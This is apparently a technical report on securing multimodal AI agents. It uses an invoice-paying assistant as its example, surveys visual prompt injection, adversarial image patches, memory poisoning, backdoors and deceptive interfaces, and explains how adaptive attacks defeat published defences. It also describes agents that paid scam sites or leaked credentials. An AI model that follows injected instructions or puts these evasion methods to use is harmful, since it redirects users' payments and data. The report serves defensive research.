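# Defending multimodal AI agents: securing perception, reasoning and memory

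## What a multimodal agent is and how it can be attacked

A multimodal agent is a computer system, built on a large language model, that takes in images, screens or sound as well as text, makes plans, keeps a memory and acts. The language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers add a component that handles images, a memory and a set of tools. Some agents call their tools through programming interfaces, while others, known as computer-use agents, view the screen and click or type as a person would. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes computer-use agents as having full access to a machine, including the power to run arbitrary commands, and provides 306 test cases for attacks that reach the agent through the screen.

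These abilities also create the security problem. An agent that pays bills has to read documents written by strangers. The same model reads those documents and decides what to do next, so whoever writes a document gains some influence over the decision.

A multimodal agent might work as an accounts assistant at a small company. Staff photograph incoming invoices. The assistant reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each photograph, compares the account with the details it stored from earlier invoices, opens the bank's web portal and pays. An attacker wants it to pay the wrong account or the wrong amount.

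### The agent loop and its four layers

An agent works in a loop. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write one pass through it, at step t, as three operations:

- Memory update: Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)
- Planning: Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)
- Action: Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

Here O is the observation, such as a photograph or one screen of the portal, which shows only part of the world. The function μ combines it with the old memory M, the previous reasoning Z and the feedback E from the last action. The model then samples a new plan, and samples an action A based on the plan and the memory. The action changes the environment, and the loop starts again.

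The accounts assistant's first observation is the photograph. Memory supplies the manager's request and the supplier's stored account number. The plan might be to pay €1,840 from the current account, and the action is to open the portal, whose login screen becomes the next observation. Several passes later, the assistant presses "confirm" and perhaps writes the account number back to memory. The payment depends on the photograph only through what the assistant carried forward in its plan and memory, so a digit misread in the first step remains in the payment unless something checks it again.

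Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, divide an agent into four components, which this report calls layers. The perception layer turns web pages, images, audio and documents into input for the model, and hidden commands can enter there among legitimate data. The reasoning layer is the language model itself, which interprets instructions and plans. The memory layer has a short-term part, the text in the model's current input, and a long-term part, usually a database that the agent searches for relevant passages. A false entry in long-term memory can cause damage weeks later. The action layer carries out steps through tools, at which point an error can cause financial losses.

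Other frameworks divide the agent differently. A Google DeepMind framework, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, adds categories for the human supervisor and for interactions between agents, through which an attack can spread. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey concerned with robots, uses five layers and twelve attack surfaces, and classifies each attack by where the first corruption occurs. That rule is useful here because nearly every attack on the accounts assistant ends in the action layer, with a payment, so classifying attacks by where they end would do little to show which defence could have stopped them.

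### How an image joins the text

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so an image has to be converted into vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains the usual method. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector. A transformer, the same kind of network that underlies language models, then combines information across patches, so that each vector reflects its patch's surroundings as well as the patch itself.

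According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. The encoder averages neighbouring patches down to a grid of 16 by 16, which leaves 256 "visual tokens", each representing a square 56 pixels wide. In a photograph of a full page, a bank account number may occupy only a few of these tokens.

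The projector then maps the visual tokens into the space the model uses for words. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the result as one sequence, X = [ṽ₁, …, ṽₙ, t₁, …, tₘ], with image vectors ṽ followed by text vectors t. For models that take several images, *RI-Prune* (2026) describes the typical order as the developer's standing instructions, then the images, then the user's question, and calls the visual tokens "soft prompts" for the language model. Each position can use information from every position before it. A sentence printed on the invoice and one typed by the finance manager therefore become vectors in the same sequence, and the same layers process both.

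Developers try to mark who wrote each stretch of text by wrapping it in role tags, which identify it as the user's words, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They also train the model to give each role a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these distinctions survive inside the model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a word. The training used identical web text in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then wrapped an entire conversation about gardening in user tags. Style overrode the tag in passages that resembled the model's own reasoning, which registered as reasoning at 85 per cent on average and as user text at only 2 per cent. The confusion also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000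 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

These experiments used only text. Tags probably work no better for images, because a tag can at most mark the whole picture and cannot separate the supplier's letterhead from a line that somebody added underneath. A reliable record of provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and who could have altered it, has to come from software outside the model.

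### What the attacker controls

The most useful way to distinguish attackers is by what they can access. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attack tools, specifies every attacker by role, the interfaces open to that role and the number of interactions allowed. One is a seller in an online shop who can post a product review that a customer's shopping agent will later read, but who cannot see the customer's orders.

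The most common attacker to imagine is someone who writes a page, a message or an invoice and waits for an agent to read it, without having to break into anything. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* examines a bank's AI assistant and considers two places for hostile content, a PDF invoice and the reference line of an incoming bank transfer. The victim has to open the invoice, but the reference line stays in the transaction history until the assistant reads it, without any action by the victim.

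An attacker might instead alter images that other people made. Someone who controls a scanning app or a shared folder can change the pixels of a real supplier's genuine invoice, and checking the sender would not reveal the change. Whoever provides the model, or a tool such as a document reader, can go further and change how the assistant behaves on every invoice, including those that no one has tampered with.

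In all these cases the user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model out of its developer's rules. For example, an employee who coaxes the accounts assistant into explaining how to forge an invoice is jailbreaking it. Ye and colleagues make the same distinction between chat jailbreaks, which come through the user's messages, and agent hijacking, which comes through content that a tool returns. A system defending against a jailbreak has to treat the user's request with suspicion, but against the attacks below, that request is the best available standard for judging whether an action is legitimate.

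### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed to alter what the model perceives. In the standard form, the attacker adds a pattern δ to an image x and keeps every pixel's change below a limit ε, so that x + δ looks like x to a person. Within that limit, the attacker searches for the pattern that pushes the model's output furthest towards the wrong answer. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) treat such patterns as noise added to a channel in *SoK*, a survey that uses terms from information theory. Such a pattern on an invoice could make the assistant read a different account number from the one the clerk sees.

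An attacker can sometimes compute the perturbation without access to the target model. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) optimised theirs on four stand-in models, then tested the images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two others. The perturbation aided prompt injection through written instructions inside an image by making degraded text legible again and refusals rarer.

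Prompt injection places an instruction in content that the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. It is called "visual" when the instruction arrives through an image or a screen. *A2AS* (2025) describes an attack that could affect the accounts assistant, in which a legitimate-looking invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences, includes a bill with an injected instruction to redirect its payment. Invoices suit these attacks well because a hostile request can pass for routine paperwork when it is appended to an ordinary invoice, as in the human attacks reported in *Render Before Reading* (2026). Against one strong model, this plain framing worked where more elaborate claims of authority often failed.

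An injection can change what the agent does or only the values it uses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates both with a payment agent. In one example, the data contains an instruction to drop a transfer to savings and pay a bill. In the other, the user asks the agent to transfer half the cost of a team dinner, and the agent does so, but a false "correction" in the transaction record has changed the total. A defence that guards only the list of steps would miss the second attack.

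The definition is harder to apply when the hostile text contains no command. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the statement is true. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent is "our bank details have changed", which honest suppliers also write. They argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this problem, because one strict enough to stop every false claim will also block some true ones. They assume that the agent cannot check the claim at the time, for example by phoning the supplier.

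A deceptive interface is a page or screen that misrepresents what it is or what its controls do. The accounts assistant might enter the payment on a copy of the bank's portal, or press a button labelled "continue" that in fact approves a new payee. This kind of attack needs no instruction to the model, though it can include one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a live site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and also carried hidden text telling language models to treat it as the authoritative address. Zscaler's researchers tested 26 models on the site. No model accepted the fake when the researchers supplied the real DeBank site for comparison. Without that reference, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

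Memory poisoning plants false or manipulative content in an agent's memory, which misleads the agent when it recalls that content later. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice in March with new bank details for a supplier, and the assistant saves them. When the real supplier sends a legitimate invoice in April, the assistant uses the saved account and pays the attacker. Inspecting a photograph of the April invoice would not reveal the attack. In GreyZone, attackers who were ordinary members of a group chat tried to plant false content in the knowledge base of a company's assistant and succeeded in 10 of 12 runs.

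A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that a particular trigger switches on. Sun and colleagues place it among attacks on learning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. A model sold for reading invoices might transcribe every document correctly until a certain small stamp appears in the corner, and then return the attacker's account number. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor because the testers do not know about the stamp. A perturbation, by contrast, exploits a weakness the model already has, so the attacker does not need to interfere with training.

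### Attacks in practice

The closest thing to a real case of wrongful payment is Zscaler's other finding, public by early July 2026. Attackers had set up websites posing as software documentation and pushed them up the search results. Hidden text told AI agents working on programming tasks that they had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error, and the sites offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

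It is less clear whether the scam ever caught a working agent. SC Media reported that the attackers' wallet had received money, but never the small sum that the site requested. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspected that the attackers kept the price low to stay under agents' spending limits. The attack also depended on how an agent reads a page, because the concealed text lay outside the visible area but remained in the DOM, the structured description of a page that a browser builds from its code. An agent working from screenshots alone would not have seen that text, whereas an attack through a photographed invoice is in the pixels.

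Agents in commercial products have also failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security firm LayerX tested an attack on six AI browsers and plug-ins, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension. The attack used a web page disguised as a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers. All six agents copied login credentials, in this case a harmless test file, from another site and handed them over as the next move in the game.

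By contrast, the attacks failed in the closest test of the accounts example. GreyZone includes a banking assistant that pays invoices, and four automated attack tools tried to redirect a payment through the text fields of an invoice. Each run allowed one planted message, and none of the 12 runs succeeded. The tools also failed in all 12 runs where they could chat with the assistant directly, for up to ten turns, to try to extract data or a payment. Zhou and colleagues interpret a failed attack as showing only that the tool could not produce the violation under the tested conditions, not that the agent is secure.

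## How to tell whether a defence works

In the banking test above, all 12 attempts to redirect an invoice payment failed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, all 12 would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. The attack tools also could not revise a failed message within a run. The strength of such evidence depends on what the testers counted and how hard they tried.

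### Detection, resistance and guarantees

Developers make three claims for their defences, and evidence for one may do little to support the others. One claim is that a defence detects attacks, meaning that it raises an alarm at hostile content, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction. The alarm protects the accounts assistant only if it leads to action, such as software blocking the invoice or a clerk looking at it.

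An agent resists an attack if, for example, it reads a malicious invoice and still pays the right account. Researchers test this by running the agent on a task and watching what it does.

A design can also guarantee that a certain class of attack cannot succeed. If the payment software accepts only accounts that the finance manager has approved, no wording on an invoice can make the assistant pay a new account, even if it deceives the model. This guarantee comes from how the software works, so it is useful to check whether its assumptions hold, which attacks fall outside it and how much work the design still allows. An approved list, for example, does not stop the assistant from paying a false amount to an approved account. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent defences, notes that designs of this kind earned near-perfect scores on tasks, most of which an agent could plan fully in advance,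 and that many real tasks do not allow this.

### What to count

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual version, for n goals and at most K attempts at each, as

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[at least one of the K attempts at goal i succeeds]

The bracket equals 1 if any attempt at a goal succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the rate is the share of goals reached, regardless of how many attempts failed. An attacker who reaches 25 of 50 goals, with up to 64 attempts at each, scores 50 per cent even if nearly every attempt failed. The rate therefore means little unless K is reported with it.

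Evaluators also have to define what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on three small open models. Translating the request into a less common language succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7 per cent when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

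An agent's actions are easier to check than its prose, but an attack on an agent can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, record whether a web agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it clicks or types there, and whether it completes the attacker's goal, such as entering a password. Under one defence, a computer-use agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7 per cent of the runs that had one but never interacted with it. That defence would look poor if reaching the page counted as a successful attack, but perfect if only completing the attacker's goal did.

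The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags as attacks. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If one invoice in 1,000 is hostile, a detector that catches every one but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless invoices would raise about 50 false alarms for each real attack. Staff would probably soon stop reading the alerts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most published evaluations leave out the false-positive rate, and calls a defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks at a 40 per cent false-positive rate impractical.

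The remaining measure is how much the defence reduces the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Attack success rate doesn't capture this loss, because an assistant that never makes payments would have a rate of zero for attacks that try to trigger one, yet would fail every legitimate payment task. False alarms cause some of the loss, but a defence that raises no alarms can also make an agent refuse ordinary work or do it badly.

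### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. To keep that chance below 5 per cent over 100 attempts, a defence would have to reduce p to about 1 in 2,000. A hundred attempts on the accounts assistant could mean 100 strange invoices to one company, which a clerk might notice, or one invoice to each of 100 companies, which would probably go unnoticed.

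Attack attempts are seldom fully independent. If several companies run the same model behind the same defence, a malicious invoice will tend to have the same result against each of them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates the effect of repeated attempts on a small open model that obeyed an injected instruction in roughly half of single attempts. The chance of at least one success was 99.6 per cent when the attacker sent ten varied prompts, and 93.6 per cent when the attacker sent the same prompt ten times.

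An average p can also mislead. If half of all tasks are immune to an attack and it succeeds 2 per cent of the time on the other half, the average is 1 per cent. With 100 attempts at each task, the attack would succeed at least once on 43 per cent of tasks, compared with 63 per cent if p were 1 per cent for every task. Even with unlimited attempts, it could not succeed on more than 50 per cent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of continued failure on any single problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over problems of very unequal difficulty can shrink far more slowly, as a power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats p as varying between prompts, with a Beta distribution, when estimating the risk from many attempts.

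The simple formula overstates the danger in these cases, but understates it when the attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises with every attempt.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

Many published evaluations replay a fixed, public list of attacks, often the hand-written ones supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking and travel tools. A detector can score well by picking up superficial features of the attacks' wording, but an attacker can then evade it by rewording them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the wording based on how the agent or the defence responds.

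*AutoDojo* tested ten defences on five models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a classifier built to recognise injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, remained effective against adaptive attacks. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a message asked than when the user named the action, so a benchmark full of precise requests will overstate how well a defence works. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a different small model, the best attack's success rate, averaged over defences, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones.

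The best-known demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack worked in a loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the promising candidates and revising them. The first method used gradients, which show how to change the text to move the model's output towards the target. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third had a language model modify earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

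| Approach | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% (search) |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% (search) |
| | RPO | 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| | StruQ | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% (search) |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | 90% (search) |
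| | PromptGuard | 94% (search) |
| | Model Armor | 90% (search) |
| | PIGuard | 71% (search) |
| Secret test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case (reinforcement learning) |
| | MELON | 89% (search) |

The search figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The two secret-test defences depend on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as the result of an injection. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

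Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defence look more effective than it is. The standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked perfect on that test. The search attack succeeded against the same undefended model 75 per cent of the time. Some defences helped, and Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate to 47 per cent, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 per cent of its legitimate tasks, down from 74 per cent.

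Human competitors and automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. The competitors, as a group, broke all of them, while the search broke 69 per cent. The competition also shows the difference between counting successful attempts and counting the goals that attackers eventually reach. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

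Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside content, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore not evidence against guarantees by design. They also say that fixing the plan in advance suits a limited set of tasks.

A good result also goes out of date, because attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack a model through text from tools in 100 scenarios. The attackers always tried to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so the target could not resist just by recognising something dangerous. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries. When the attacker was Argon itself, the same target resisted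 in 87 scenarios after 150 queries and in 66 after the full budget of 320.

### Injections from live websites

Attacks that researchers invent may differ from the ones that agents encounter in use. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark mostly from attacks of the second kind. Most of these researchers work at Perplexity, a company that makes an AI browser, so they had access to the material but also have a commercial interest in the results.

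The researchers started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained a working injection, and the researchers kept pages that got at least four of the six votes. They then rewrote each page to protect privacy but kept the injection word for word. The dataset has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections seen on live sites and the rest come from an earlier benchmark. Each pair has an attacked page and the same page without the injection, so a detector cannot score well by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. Every page is provided as HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

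Most candidate pages entered the collection because Perplexity's own classifier had flagged them or because they matched known phrases, and the voting models then had to classify them as injections. The benchmark lacks injections too subtle for any of these methods to detect, so detection rates on it are probably somewhat higher than on the open web.

General models made poor detectors when Chen and colleagues simply prompted them to look for injections. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate overall and missed fewer than 4 per cent of the attacks in HTML, but it flagged between 13.8 and 15.1 per cent of harmless pages, depending on the text format. GPT-5.5 flagged 19 to 21 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 21 to 28 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 kept false alarms below 5 per cent but missed about a fifth of the attacks in HTML. Four smaller models were tested on screenshots, and the best of them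 flagged 28 per cent of harmless pages. GPT-5.4 nano was passable on text but missed most of the attacks in images.

The benchmark also separates detection from resistance more clearly than earlier tests. Fifteen models carried out a user's task on each attacked page and separately classified the Markdown version of the same page. They followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of those (74.15 per cent) the same model had flagged the page as an attack when classifying it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 per cent of pages, GPT-5.5 on 1.97 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59 per cent.

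The judge, another language model, counted an injected instruction as "followed" if the agent made any move towards carrying it out, even a partial or unsuccessful one. The agent's own instructions also required it to finish every step without pausing for confirmation. Both choices may have raised the absolute rates, but they don't easily explain the overlap. In most of these cases, the model could recognise the attack when asked, but the task didn't include an instruction to look for one. A separate check before the task would have caught many of these attacks, but it would also have raised all the false alarms just described.

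Chen and colleagues ran the adaptive test on seven agents and 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The first attempt used the original injection. After each failure, one model diagnosed the problem and another rewrote the injection, changing its wording, format or position but leaving the rest of the page alone. To succeed, some injections only had to make the agent give the user a false or altered answer, while others had to make it change the state of an application, for instance by sending a message or editing a file.

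| Agent | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Goals that change application state | Goals in the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
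| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The last two columns also cover up to 64 attempts. Goals that involve changing application state are the closest to the accounts assistant's problem, because a payment makes that kind of change. On those goals, the two most resistant agents did much better than their overall figures suggest, though a rate of 7.90 per cent would still be alarming for an agent with access to a bank account.

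The original injections ranked the agents in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looked four times safer than Sonnet 5 before the injections were adapted, but was twice as vulnerable afterwards. The formula for independent attempts gives the same wrong order. Applied to the first column, it predicts that 64 attempts would succeed on about 27 per cent of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 73 per cent for Sonnet 5, but the actual figures were 65 and 31 per cent. Rewriting evidently made the injections much more likely to succeed against GPT-5.5, while Sonnet 5 seems to have been weak on a few tasks and to have resisted nearly every attempt on many others.

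All the agents in the adaptive test read pages as Markdown text and saw no screenshots, so the table is evidence about text injections, not about attacks through images such as a photographed invoice. The researchers' own small detector, which also screened text in this test, slowed the attacks on one agent but did not stop them.

### Adaptive attacks through the screen

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence on images. Their attack is a pop-up on a familiar website with an innocent-looking message, such as a request to sign in again. The button's harmful destination is in the page's code but not on the screen. They tested ten defences on a computer-use agent that saw only screenshots, and eleven on an agent that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds.

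After adaptation, the attacker's goal succeeded in about 92 per cent of runs on average for both agents. That average says less than it seems to, because the fixed pop-ups already succeeded in about 90 per cent of runs with no defence, and most of the defences made no difference even to those. The informative cases are the defences that had appeared to work:

| Defence, on the screenshot-only agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
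|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| SnapGuard (checks the image for signs of injection) | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-context examples of cautious behaviour | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard's early success was partly due to chance. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, and the test pages happened to be plain, though an attacker could have chosen a different background.

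DeAction's results show why every attack success rate should be reported with a false alarm rate. It raised an alarm in 5 of 60 harmless runs with the screenshot-only agent, but in 43 of 60 with the other agent. The researchers also retrained an existing detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. After retraining, the success rate of the fixed attacks fell to 0 per cent, but the detector flagged 38.9 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 76.7 per cent for the other, apparently because it had learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

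The agents here ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and larger models may resist better. But an attacker may not need 10 rounds with the victim's own agent. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues refined their pop-ups on that model, then showed them unchanged to agents built on two others. The attacks succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of runs on average. Someone targeting the accounts assistant could practise in private on a similar system and send only the version that worked.

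## Protecting image processing from hidden perturbations

A clerk watching the accounts assistant's screen could have noticed the pop-ups in those tests, but not an adversarial perturbation, because an invoice containing one looks normal to a person.

### How a perturbation works

Let x be an image, with every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and let F be the vision encoder. The attacker picks a target v, such as the encoder's output for an invoice with another account number, and looks for the change δ that solves

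minimise ‖F(x + δ) − v‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. Images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 allows a shift of up to 16 levels. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard search method, projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each value helps the attack, moves every value a small step in that direction, cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats.

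An attacker who wants a particular action can aim at the model's final output instead. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe this targeted attack as minimising the model's loss on a chosen text y:

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x + δ, p)

Here p is the written prompt. A low total means the model will probably write the attacker's text word for word. Malik and colleagues find that the attack still works mainly through the vision encoder, which is why most defences work on the image or the encoder.

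For sound, x is a recorded waveform. The experiments below all used images, though, and their results may not hold for audio.

### What perturbations do to agents

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested "malicious image patches" on computer-use agents. Each patch covered about a seventh of the screen, either in a desktop wallpaper or as the picture in a social media post. The agents used Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models and ran in Windows Agent Arena, a simulated Windows computer. A patch counted as successful only if it made the model write an exact copy of a target malicious program, which the agent's software would then run.

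A patch computed for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair but never on a screenshot with a different layout. Patches computed over 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on new requests and new screenshots. They succeeded every time if the model always chose its most likely next word, and in 75 to 90 per cent of outputs if it sampled its words at random.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed the attack through to its effect on the computer. They placed a 700-by-500-pixel patch on web pages that an agent visited during a harmless task. Each patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal and enter a damaging command, such as one to copy a private key or stop a service. They combined 15 such goals with two kinds of page and four harmless tasks, and ran each combination once on each of five small open models, for a total of 600 runs.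 They computed each patch on the model it was used against, changing pixel values by up to 32/255.

| Model | Text: model writes the command | Action: software accepts it | Environment: the damage occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
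| All 600 runs | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The falling percentages are not very reassuring, because Liu and colleagues trace many of the failures to malformed commands, missed clicks and agents that kept inspecting the page without acting. A more competent agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes and so carry out more of the attacks. In one successful attack, the agent copied the target file and then went back to installing the software the user had asked for.

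These patches were also very sensitive to position. In a separate check, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its original place on the page, and in none of 96 trials at eight other places. However, an attacker can prepare for a defence that exploits this sensitivity by shuffling the layout. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, perturbed a single product picture or profile photo to make a shopping or booking agent choose the attacker's listing, and varied the image's position and neighbours while computing the perturbation. With a limit of 16/255, the browser clicked on that listing in 91.9 per cent of cases on average, across 2,250 tasks that the agents had completed correctly without the attack. In tests of one agent on public websites, 86.9 per cent of the attacked tasks ended in the purchase,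 booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted.

All three attacks require access to the model's internal parameters, or to those of a similar model. Han and colleagues' images still worked 81 to 94 per cent of the time on close relatives of the model they were computed on, but only 4.5 to 24 per cent on models with a different architecture. The accounts assistant could therefore have two unrelated models read each account number and stop if they disagree. An attacker can respond by computing one image against several models at once. Aichberger and colleagues made a single patch that hijacked agents running on three Llama models in more than 90 per cent of outputs, although it failed on a fourth. Balakrishnan and Mendapara computed perturbations on four stand-in models that also affected commercial systems.

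### Simple transformations

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so the defence that takes the least computation is to change those values before the image reaches the model. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Shrinking the image also merges neighbouring pixels, and adding random noise changes every value slightly.

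Han and colleagues applied three of these transformations to every product image on the page:

| Transformation | Legitimate tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 1 | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The strongest noise cut the attack's success by 46 percentage points, but it also cut the completion of legitimate tasks by 41 points. It seems to have weakened the attack by impairing the agent's vision in general. Blur did not reduce task completion here, but these agents were choosing among pictures of products. Reading a 20-digit account number from a photograph depends much more on fine detail, so blur might interfere with it.

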